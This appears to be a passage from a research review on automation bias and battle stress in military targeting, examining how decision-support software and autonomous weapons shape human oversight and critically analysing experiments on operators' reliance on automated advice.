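# Automation bias and battle stress in wars fought with automated weapons

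## Automated weapons, decision aids and battle stress

Automated weapons and decision aids take over part of the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets. Some only sort information and recommend a course of action. Others steer a munition over its last few hundred metres, and some select and attack targets without further human action once a soldier has switched them on. Armed forces that use them generally still expect a person to approve the attack, or at least to be able to stop it. The protection this human oversight gives depends heavily on the state of mind of the person exercising it.

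Two fields of research bear on that state of mind. The first developed from studies of cockpits and control rooms and examines automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants. The second is part of military medicine and examines battle stress, the psychological strain of taking part in war. Both apply to an officer who works through a list of recommended targets or a pilot who watches a strike on a screen.

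Automation in war is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that the US military deployed the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems in the 1980s, and that both could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators had activated that mode. Software that helps decide what to attack is a newer development.

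### The steps of an attack

US doctrine divides an attack on a target that turns up during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* specifies what each step must produce. Targets that staff have known about for longer go through a slower planning cycle with essentially the same checks. In real attacks, steps overlap, run in parallel or go backwards.

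*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, uses an invented case to illustrate what such software does. The target is a group of military vehicles hidden near a town, and the case fits the six steps well.

Image-recognition software can search satellite pictures for the vehicles faster than analysts can, marking whatever looks out of place. In the invented case, the system also draws on intercepted messages between enemy commanders and on social media posts by residents who have seen unusual military movement. This step produces only candidate targets. In another fictional account, Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which is openly critical of these systems, algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity within a month. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go.

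The fix step must establish what the objects are and their exact positions. Doctrine requires positive identification by eye, electronic signature or other physical evidence, and software helps by matching reports from different sensors. Sensors then track the vehicles, because a recorded position is wrong once a vehicle moves. If the sensors lose track of a vehicle, staff must repeat the fix step and possibly the find step. Software can also maintain a track and send alerts. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) cites a reported Israeli system that uses mobile-phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person is at a given place.

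Most of the safeguards are in the step that doctrine calls "target". Staff check the vehicles against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the directives on when a force may fire), the no-strike list and the list of restricted targets. They estimate collateral damage (harm to nearby civilians and civilian property), match a weapon to the target and obtain approval. This can take longer than any other step. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's case, the software has already ranked the vehicles among other targets, with a confidence level and a damage estimate for each, and has paired available aircraft with munitions. Then new intelligence indicates that the vehicles are about to leave. The analyst asks for options that use only what is already on station, and the system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate. A commander and a military lawyer weigh the added risk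 to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. Tucker (2026) reported on a tool built for this part of the work in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

After approval, staff confirm once more that the target is hostile and send the weapon's operator the order to engage. In the last step, staff use sensors to check the site again and judge whether the strike had its intended effect and whether to attack again. Software can transmit the order and help assess the damage.

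In this account, a human always gives the approval, but the commander sees vehicles that software has selected and ranked, along with its estimate of civilian harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the system has shaped the decision before the human formally makes it. They argue from an invented example, and only experiments and case records can show how readily real officers accept the software's framing.

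The chain from report to strike could be fast even before these systems existed. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts how a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003. A B-1 bomber changed course to strike at 2.48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. Hussein survived, and US troops captured him that December. Speed in the later steps cannot make up for a first report that is wrong or out of date.

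### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known claim about how software affects this process concerns the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from Palantir that grew out of a 2017 Pentagon programme. Maven collects data from satellites and other sensors, highlights images for analysts to review, sends a proposed target through the chain of command for approval and then to a firing unit, and stores the damage assessment.

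*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

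The corps developed and tested Maven in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that start with basic simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. John Cogbill, a general in the corps quoted by MeriTalk (2024), said the series began in 2020 as an exercise in finding potential targets by machine and passing them digitally to a shooter. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. They date the 20-person result to 2022.

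So the comparison is between a peacetime exercise unit and a cell that was fighting a war. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, and watched one development exercise, but the brief gives the staffing figures without a citation and doesn't define "performance". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also overstate the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?*, writing that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, whereas Probasco compared headcounts. A smaller staff also doesn't imply better targeting. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reported that there was no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

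Even a staff reduction much smaller than a hundredfold would change the job of the people who remain. How much it changes depends on what the 2,000 used to do, which the brief doesn't describe. Little scrutiny has been lost if most of them copied coordinates from one system to another and collected signatures, but a good deal has if many of them could question a target. Probasco adds that Army leaders hope firing units will make a thousand decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target, which works out to one every 3.6 seconds.

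Maven has meanwhile spread far beyond the corps. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, after the war against Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These are the Pentagon's own numbers, and they do not show how many users handle targets.

### What the human does

Maven makes recommendations and relays information, but it does not fly or fire as drones and autonomous weapons do. The person involved has a different job with a drone than with an autonomous weapon.

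| Arrangement | Who picks out the particular target | The person's decisive act | What the person can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | Software proposes, staff choose | Accepting or rejecting a recommendation | Cancel the order before anyone fires |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | The crew, with analysts and commanders | Releasing the weapon | Steer a laser-guided missile away in its last seconds |
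| FPV drone with automated terminal guidance | The pilot, on the drone's video picture | Locking the software on to the target | Break off, if the radio link holds and the design allows it |
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon, by matching sensor data to a stored profile | Activating it | Override it, if there is a link and enough time |

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a human may accept or reject. Examples include Maven, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Ukraine's Delta. Blanchard and Bruun stress that any harm from such a system is indirect. If the software labels a civilian car as a military vehicle, no harm results unless a person believes the label and acts on it. The human safeguard therefore works only if that person can and does challenge the output.

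Remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American Reaper, are novel more for their crew's distance than for their automation. A pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the camera and the targeting laser, sit in a ground station that may be on another continent. They can watch a place for hours before a strike and often keep watching after it. Using one aircraft to both detect and attack a target can also shorten the approval process without artificial intelligence, because the target and engage steps may then go ahead without lengthy coordination, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine.

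A first-person-view (FPV) drone is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it through its camera, usually from near the front. Jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link just as the drone descends on its target, so developers added terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle or a position on the screen, and software tracks it and flies the drone the rest of the way. The pilot still chooses the target, but after the link is lost, the pilot cannot correct the software if it starts tracking a neighbouring object, or call off the drone if someone walks into its path.

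An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain artificial intelligence, and some classifications include land mines. A person decides in advance the type of target, the area and the length of time, and the weapon determines the specific target, place and moment of attack within those limits. Blanchard and Bruun call the resulting risk direct, because a false identification leads straight to an attack unless something intervenes.

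Some machines can be either a decision aid or an autonomous weapon, depending on their mode. A Patriot battery leaves it to the operator to engage a selected target in manual mode, but engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military and legal writers often describe such differences by the human's place in the loop, the cycle from sensing to action. A human is in the loop if the system cannot attack until that person acts, and on the loop if the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the system attacks and nobody can intervene. A Patriot operator is in the loop in manual mode and on the loop when supervising auto-fire with a way to stop it. An FPV pilot may pass through all three positions in a few seconds, in the loop until the drone locks onto its target, on the loop while the video link lasts,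 and out of the loop once the link is lost.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the US Navy's flight manual for the F/A-18, which tells pilots to remain "out of the loop" during a catapult launch but to monitor it closely. By the definitions above, these pilots are on the loop. They keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe departure better than they can, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that adding human control does not always add safety, and that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security.

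The first half of that argument relies too heavily on the aeroplane example, and the second half does not need it. Engineers can calculate the right launch angle and test it thousands of times. Deciding whether the trucks at a community centre belong to an army is a different sort of problem, because the computer may give a wrong answer with high confidence and a person who knows the town may be right. US policy avoids terms such as "human in the loop". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Neither wording settles whether the person has the time and information to refuse.

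### From shell shock to combat stress

Battle stress, broadly defined, ranges from shaking hands or a sleepless night after an attack to lasting conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and moral injury. It first became widely known as shell shock, a term the British army psychologist Charles Myers brought into the medical literature in 1915. Many doctors then suspected that exploding shells had physically damaged the nervous system, but men who had been nowhere near an explosion developed the same tremors, mutism and paralysis, so doctors increasingly attributed the condition to psychological strain. In the Second World War, American doctors called it combat exhaustion and treated it with rest close to the front. Armed forces later adopted the term combat stress reaction for an acute breakdown that anyone may suffer under enough pressure, which they distinguish from disorders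 that persist after the fighting.

Doctors based their ideas about battle stress largely on soldiers within reach of enemy fire. First-person-view (FPV) drone pilots are still within reach, but a Reaper crew may work from another continent while seeing the people it kills more clearly than an artilleryman ever did. A targeting officer may approve many strikes without seeing any of the people they kill. Distance and automation should reduce battle stress if danger is its main cause, but they may only shift it to other people or change its form if killing, watching or feeling responsible matters as much.

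How does automation change the judgement of the person who must accept, reject or stop an attack? How does it change the strain on the people who fight with these systems and those who live beneath them?

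## What automation bias is and how it arises

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who approves a wrong target on a computer's recommendation has not necessarily shown this bias. If the software is right nine times in ten and the officer has no better information, accepting its recommendations is sensible, even though about one in ten will be wrong. To diagnose the bias, an investigator has to know how often the system is right, how often the person would be right alone, and what else the person knew or could have looked up.

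Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear what someone would have decided without the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is one reason the bias is hard to prove in a given case. The European Union's AI Act exempts purely military systems, but it is, to their knowledge, the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act describes automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Read literally, that would include an officer who relies on excellent software out of habit and is right to do so.

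### Two kinds of error

A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an automated system. For example, targeting software labels a lorry as a rocket launcher, and an officer approves the strike even though the live video shows the lorry is carrying irrigation pipes.

An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Suppose that in another attack the software is designed to alert the officer when civilians come near the target. A bus stops beside the target, in plain view on the officer's screen, but no alert appears and the officer doesn't cancel the attack. Omission errors can let enemies escape, but this one kills civilians, as the commission error did in the earlier attack.

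Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because one assumes it works. It concerns where a person looks, whereas automation bias concerns how much weight the person gives the output. An officer who never looked at the video of the lorry was complacent, while one who saw the pipes and still trusted the label was biased but not complacent. Complacency can go unnoticed for months if the software happens to be right.

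Researchers differ on how to distinguish automation bias from complacency. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested what people do the first time a previously faultless aid fails. They treated wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as the test of complacency. Under the older and more common definition, both omission and commission errors count as automation bias, and complacency can lead to either.

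An officer who doubts a label may still approve the target because a standing order requires officers to accept every target above a certain confidence score. In that case, whoever wrote the order has over-relied on the system, and the officer has only obeyed. Kahn and colleagues allow for this by treating automation bias as human error unless procedures instruct operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. Training officers to be more sceptical will achieve little if the order does not let them refuse.

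### The founding studies

The usual definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who wrote in the 1990s that people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Their 1996 chapter is a standard reference. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios that gave them chances both to miss problems the automation had not announced and to follow the automation when it was wrong.

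But pilots also miss things in cockpits without automation. Skitka's group therefore had to compare people who had an aid with people who didn't, to find out whether the aid itself makes people less watchful. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in full. She, Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it to the industry as a warning about cockpit design.

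Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could give wrong directives or miss events, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The other half used only the gauges and the map.

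There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but her average implies 59%.) When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65%, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

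Yet the aided group did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The aid was right on 88 events, and its help on those outweighed its harm on the other 12. These scores weight every event equally, but in targeting a single wrong directive may do more harm than many correct ones prevent, so a better average would not be enough to show whether the aid was worth having.

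Two reviews then brought the research together. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined complacency and automation bias, which researchers had typically considered separately, in one model based on attention. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched several fields but focused on healthcare. They noted that most research, like Skitka's, found better overall performance with decision support, and that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. The problem persists with newer technology. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a recent review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when diagnosing with an advanced language model.

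### From shortcut to over-reliance

An analyst who is given a recommendation can simply agree with it instead of studying the image, comparing it with other reports and forming a view. The harder the answer is to check, the more effort agreeing saves. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found the bias even among people who had only a single task, typically a diagnosis that took a lot of mental work to verify. Most specialists in how people work with machines had thought the bias arose when several tasks competed. The evidence is limited, because few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

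With an answer already on the screen, people look elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Prescribing experiments also fit this account: people with decision support spent a smaller share of their time viewing drug references, and less viewing went with more errors of both kinds. Where the freed attention goes is less clear. Skitka's aided students missed far more unannounced events, but they tracked the moving target no better than the others and found the session just as hard. (Attention also flags during a long watch, with or without an aid, which is a separate problem.)

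People may also assume the machine has information it doesn't have. Kahn and colleagues describe users who attribute decision-making abilities to a system beyond what its designers intended and who, in severe cases, trust its output over contrary evidence. The officer looking at the irrigation pipes may suppose that the software has detected something else, perhaps a radio signal, which is tempting to believe because it is sometimes true.

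People can over-rely on an aid without overestimating its accuracy. The students in Skitka's experiment guessed, on average, that the aid's directives were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. A record of button presses doesn't show whether they never looked at the instruments or looked and discounted them.

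Some people treat the machine as a colleague who shares the duty to watch. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong directives (0.66). They answered the questionnaire afterwards, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done. Psychologists call a similar effect in human groups social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

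Adding a second person did little to reduce automation bias in Skitka's experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in crews of two. The crews made about as many errors of each kind as people working alone. Both crew members had to monitor the instruments, although the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. *Check the box!*, a study of automated hiring, reports that holding people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy has worked better in flight simulations. Checking less because the machine seems to be in charge is different from moral buffering, the psychological term for feeling less guilty about the outcome.

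### Why people miss more of a dependable aid's errors

Each correct recommendation strengthens these habits. An analyst who checks a hundred recommendations and finds every one right has spent hours on work that changed nothing. The next check seems less worthwhile, so the analyst shortens or skips it. The analyst then catches fewer of the software's errors, which makes it seem more reliable than it is. Erratic software interrupts this process, because each visible mistake gives the analyst a reason to check again.

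Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that research had consistently shown that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. But the aids also differed in how steady their accuracy was, and the variation may have kept people alert, so the comparison supports a narrower claim than theirs.

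More automation bias doesn't necessarily mean more total mistakes. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 recommendations. The first is right 99% of the time, and its users catch 20% of its errors, so 8 of its 10 errors get through. The second is right 80% of the time, and its users catch 70% of its errors, so 60 of its 200 get through. The first system is much safer overall, but the people checking it contribute far less. An armed force that relies on human checks to stop a rare and grave mistake therefore gets the least protection from them when its software is most accurate.

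The review *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues built up radiologists' trust with a run of correct suggestions. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Part of each fall comes from losing good advice, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the initial run because every reader began with it. The results do suggest that expertise reduces over-reliance without removing it.

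### When it pays to defer

Calibrated reliance means following automated advice as often as its accuracy justifies, given one's own accuracy. Suppose an operator classifying vehicles as military or civilian is right 72% of the time, and an automated aid is right 90% of the time. In the first case, their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The table also gives a case in which they share many of their errors.

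| Outcome in 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 648 | 700 |
| Only the aid right | 252 | 200 |
| Only the operator right | 72 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 28 | 80 |

When the operator and the aid disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 324 cases, and the aid is right in 252 of these, or 78%. The operator should therefore accept the aid's answer when they disagree, despite being right most of the time overall. If the aid were right only 50% of the time, it would be right in 140 of 500 disagreements, or 28%, and operators should keep their own answer.

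The same comparison gives a general rule. Let *p* be the operator's accuracy and *q* the aid's. The probability that only the aid is right is *q*(1 − *p*), and the probability that only the operator is right is *p*(1 − *q*). Deferring is more accurate if the first probability is larger, that is, if *q* − *pq* > *p* − *pq*, which simplifies to *q* > *p*. An operator with no further information about the case should therefore defer only to an aid more accurate than themselves.

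In targeting, independence is a doubtful assumption, because the operator and the aid may both depend on the same blurred image or false report. In the table's last column, their accuracies are still 72% and 90%, but they share 80 errors. The rule for disagreements still holds, and the aid is now right in 91% of them. But agreement is less reassuring, because when the two agree, they are both wrong 10% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors are independent. Of the aid's 100 mistakes, an independent operator would dispute 72, but this operator disputes only 20. Seeing the aid's answer before forming a view has a similar effect, because the operator's opinion is then partly a copy of the aid's.

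The rule also holds only on average across all disagreements, and it can fail badly for the ones that matter most. Suppose again that errors are independent, that each party is as accurate on military vehicles as on civilian ones, and that only 100 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. The aid will say "military" and the operator "civilian" for about 25 military vehicles and 65 civilian ones. The aid is right in only 28% of these disputes, although it is right 90% of the time overall. An operator who deferred to the aid in these disputes because of its overall accuracy would approve mostly civilian targets.

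Even sensible deference to an automated aid can leave the human contributing nothing to the decision. Schuler and Yang had 41 people perform a tracking task while detecting threats with the help of an imperfect aid. As the participants gained experience, they relied on the aid more and scored better, and a significant number came to use it in an extreme, all-or-nothing way. When an aid is more accurate than its user, and the user cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, the best policy is to always follow it, but a user who does so stops none of its mistakes.

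### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is rejecting or discounting automated advice that should have been followed. Kahn and colleagues note that people may do this even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternatives. In the example above, an operator who overrules the better aid in every disagreement is right 72% of the time instead of 90%.

Kahn and colleagues argue that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but that a lack of bias doesn't imply aversion, since a well-calibrated user shows neither. The first claim holds for someone who treats all advice alike, but the same person may accept wrong advice in some cases and reject correct advice in others. Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people the verdicts of a simulated face-recognition system. On average, these people were less accurate than the system alone, because they overturned correct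 verdicts, failed to correct wrong ones, or both.

A general warning not to trust the machine may only replace one error, accepting bad advice, with another, rejecting good advice. If the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, an operator who always defers to the 90% aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Suppose that after a warning the operator overrules the aid in half of their disagreements, chosen at random. The operator then corrects 36 of the aid's mistakes but rejects 126 of its correct answers, so the total number of wrong decisions rises to 190. To reduce both errors, the operator needs some sign of which recommendations are unsound, such as the pipes on the lorry, and enough time to look for it.

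In a study of one- and two-person crews, Skitka warned some students about automation bias. Students told only that they could check the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement, and a "Verify" prompt with each directive made no difference. The warned students, whose training explained omission and commission errors, followed 2.59, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others. Skitka did not count how often students ignored correct directives, so the warned students may have learned to recognise bad advice, or they may just have taken less advice of any kind.

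## What experiments on targeting decisions have found

The classic experiments on automation bias used simulated cockpits and clinics. More recently, several teams have tested people who had to decide whether something was a target, and their results seem to conflict. In a simulated drone task, participants usually gave up their own answer when a robot disagreed with it. Labels that imitated AI had no measurable effect on Australian cadets, and Israeli military personnel approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from a human. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams set different tasks and measured reliance differently.

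### A drone task with nothing left to check

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants fly a simulated armed drone to 12 places and identify targets from memory. At each place, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a tick for enemies and half with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say which mark it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then chose to fire a missile or withdraw. To make participants take the task seriously, the experimenters first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does.

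The robot did no analysis and agreed with the participant's first answer in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether that answer was correct. In its introductory speech, it told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Participants did not learn during the session whether their answers were correct.

| Result | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
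|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

A participant who always switched to the robot's answer when it disagreed would have been right in only about 28% of disagreements in the laboratory and 35% online, because switching helps only if the first answer was wrong. Over the whole session, accuracy fell by about half as much as the table suggests, because the robot agreed with participants in half of the trials and they almost never changed an answer it had confirmed.

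Participants were most likely to defer to the robot when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who reversed an identification had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. Online, conversational replies raised the reversal rate slightly, from 65% with a machine that only displayed text to 68% or 69% with machines that talked. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves deferred to it more often.

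Participants had little chance to learn how reliable the robot was in 12 trials without feedback, although Holbrook and colleagues point out that people might have been expected to ignore a partner that disagreed half the time. If a participant is right 72% of the time and a partner is right 90% of the time, like the aid in the earlier vehicle example, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in at least six of 12 trials about one time in six. Six disagreements are therefore weak evidence of a bad partner. Deferring to the robot would have been correct if it had been as capable as participants believed. Their mistake was to assume it had that skill when their only evidence was that the experimenters had provided it. This finding applies to people meeting a new system for the first time and doesn't show how they treat a system after they have seen it fail.

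Participants were also less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to persuade people to do harm than to persuade them not to. If so, wrong advice to attack would do somewhat less damage than one would expect from the overall figures. The researchers state that the task does not model how armed forces identify targets.

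### Telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task in which people could still look at the object they were judging. They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

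Participants had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. Participants gave a first answer and could change it after receiving advice from what the survey described as an algorithm or a human analyst, though some rounds included no advice. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

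People with the least background in AI leaned slightly towards rejecting the algorithm. Those with a little background over-relied on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their grasp of a subject. How far people relied on advice also depended on the difficulty of the round, their general trust in AI and how the adviser's training was described.

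"Background" here means something looser than expertise. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so knowledge counted for only one fifth of the index. The rest came from familiarity, such as having read about AI in the news, and experience, such as programming or using a translation app. The experimenters also didn't assign people a level of background, so people at different points on the curve may differ in age, schooling or other ways, and a short course on AI might not move a soldier along it.

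Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Three years later, in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited by the director of a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

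The cadets differed from the young civilians in accuracy as well as in how they used advice. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance. The civilians therefore had little to lose by taking advice from a source that might be more accurate.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to determine the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The difference between the groups remained clear after controlling for practice accuracy, sex, age, background in AI, and beliefs about AI. None of those factors predicted following wrong advice.

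Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, explains the cadets' better results, though they concede that they can't prove it. Their model offers little evidence that the teaching about AI helped, because background in AI had almost no effect once they separated cadets from civilians. However, they tested for a straight-line effect, so they might have missed one that rises and then levels off. Selection for the academy, general military training or motivation could also explain the cadets' results.

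Timing could also explain the difference, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots spread in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. Yet they attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to tools that had appeared since 2022. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 43% of them were male, compared with 72% of the cadets. A civilian sample from the same year and country as the cadets would have been a better test.

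### What the West Point percentages count

The published rates of 3.9% for the cadets (20 of 516 trials) and 9.0% for the civilians (143 of 1,592) appear to be shares of all easier trials with advice from the algorithm, right or wrong. The 702 civilians had 3,510 easier trials, and the algorithm was the adviser in four of the nine conditions, which gives about 1,560 trials. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 524. Both results are close to the published totals. If so, the rates are lower than the chance that a person follows wrong advice when given it, because the totals also include trials where the advice was right.

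Roughly half the advice was wrong, so counting only those trials should about double the rates. The rates did about double in the statistical model, which Kahn and colleagues confined to 870 wrong-advice trials. It predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These figures are better for estimating how many bad recommendations a human would let through.

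Even these figures include trials in which the person had no reason to change their answer. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts a first answer only if that answer was right. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, the civilians switched in roughly a third of the trials where wrong advice contradicted them, and the cadets in about a tenth. These estimates are rough, and time pressure may have made first answers less accurate, in which case both rates would be higher. But they are the fairest figures to compare with the 58% and 67% in the drone task, and they are still much lower.

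The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But they count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly and kept that answer after the algorithm agreed therefore seems to count as averse.

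About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials would have carried correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of those as aversion. But if the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, only about 60 of the 258 trials began with a wrong answer. In that case, most of the 229 must be trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice. This is an inference from the counts, although the paper describes the advice as contradicting the first answer. If the inference is right, the experiment doesn't show that cadets are as averse as civilians, or that aversion is more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

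The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. The young civilians responded to neither the testing nor the type of adviser. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, which it would be in real service if the description were accurate. In the experiment, the cadets were responding only to the description, because the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other.

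### Labels on a gunner's screen

Software can also influence a decision without recommending anything, by naming what is in the picture. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested this with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The trainees played the gunner of a remote weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

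In some clips the stranger carried a rifle or other gun, and in others a camera or a phone. The experimenters added correct labels to some clips, incorrect labels to others, and none to the rest. The labels imitated commercial software that draws a box round an object and names it. Trainees' accuracy did not rise significantly with correct labels or fall significantly with incorrect ones.

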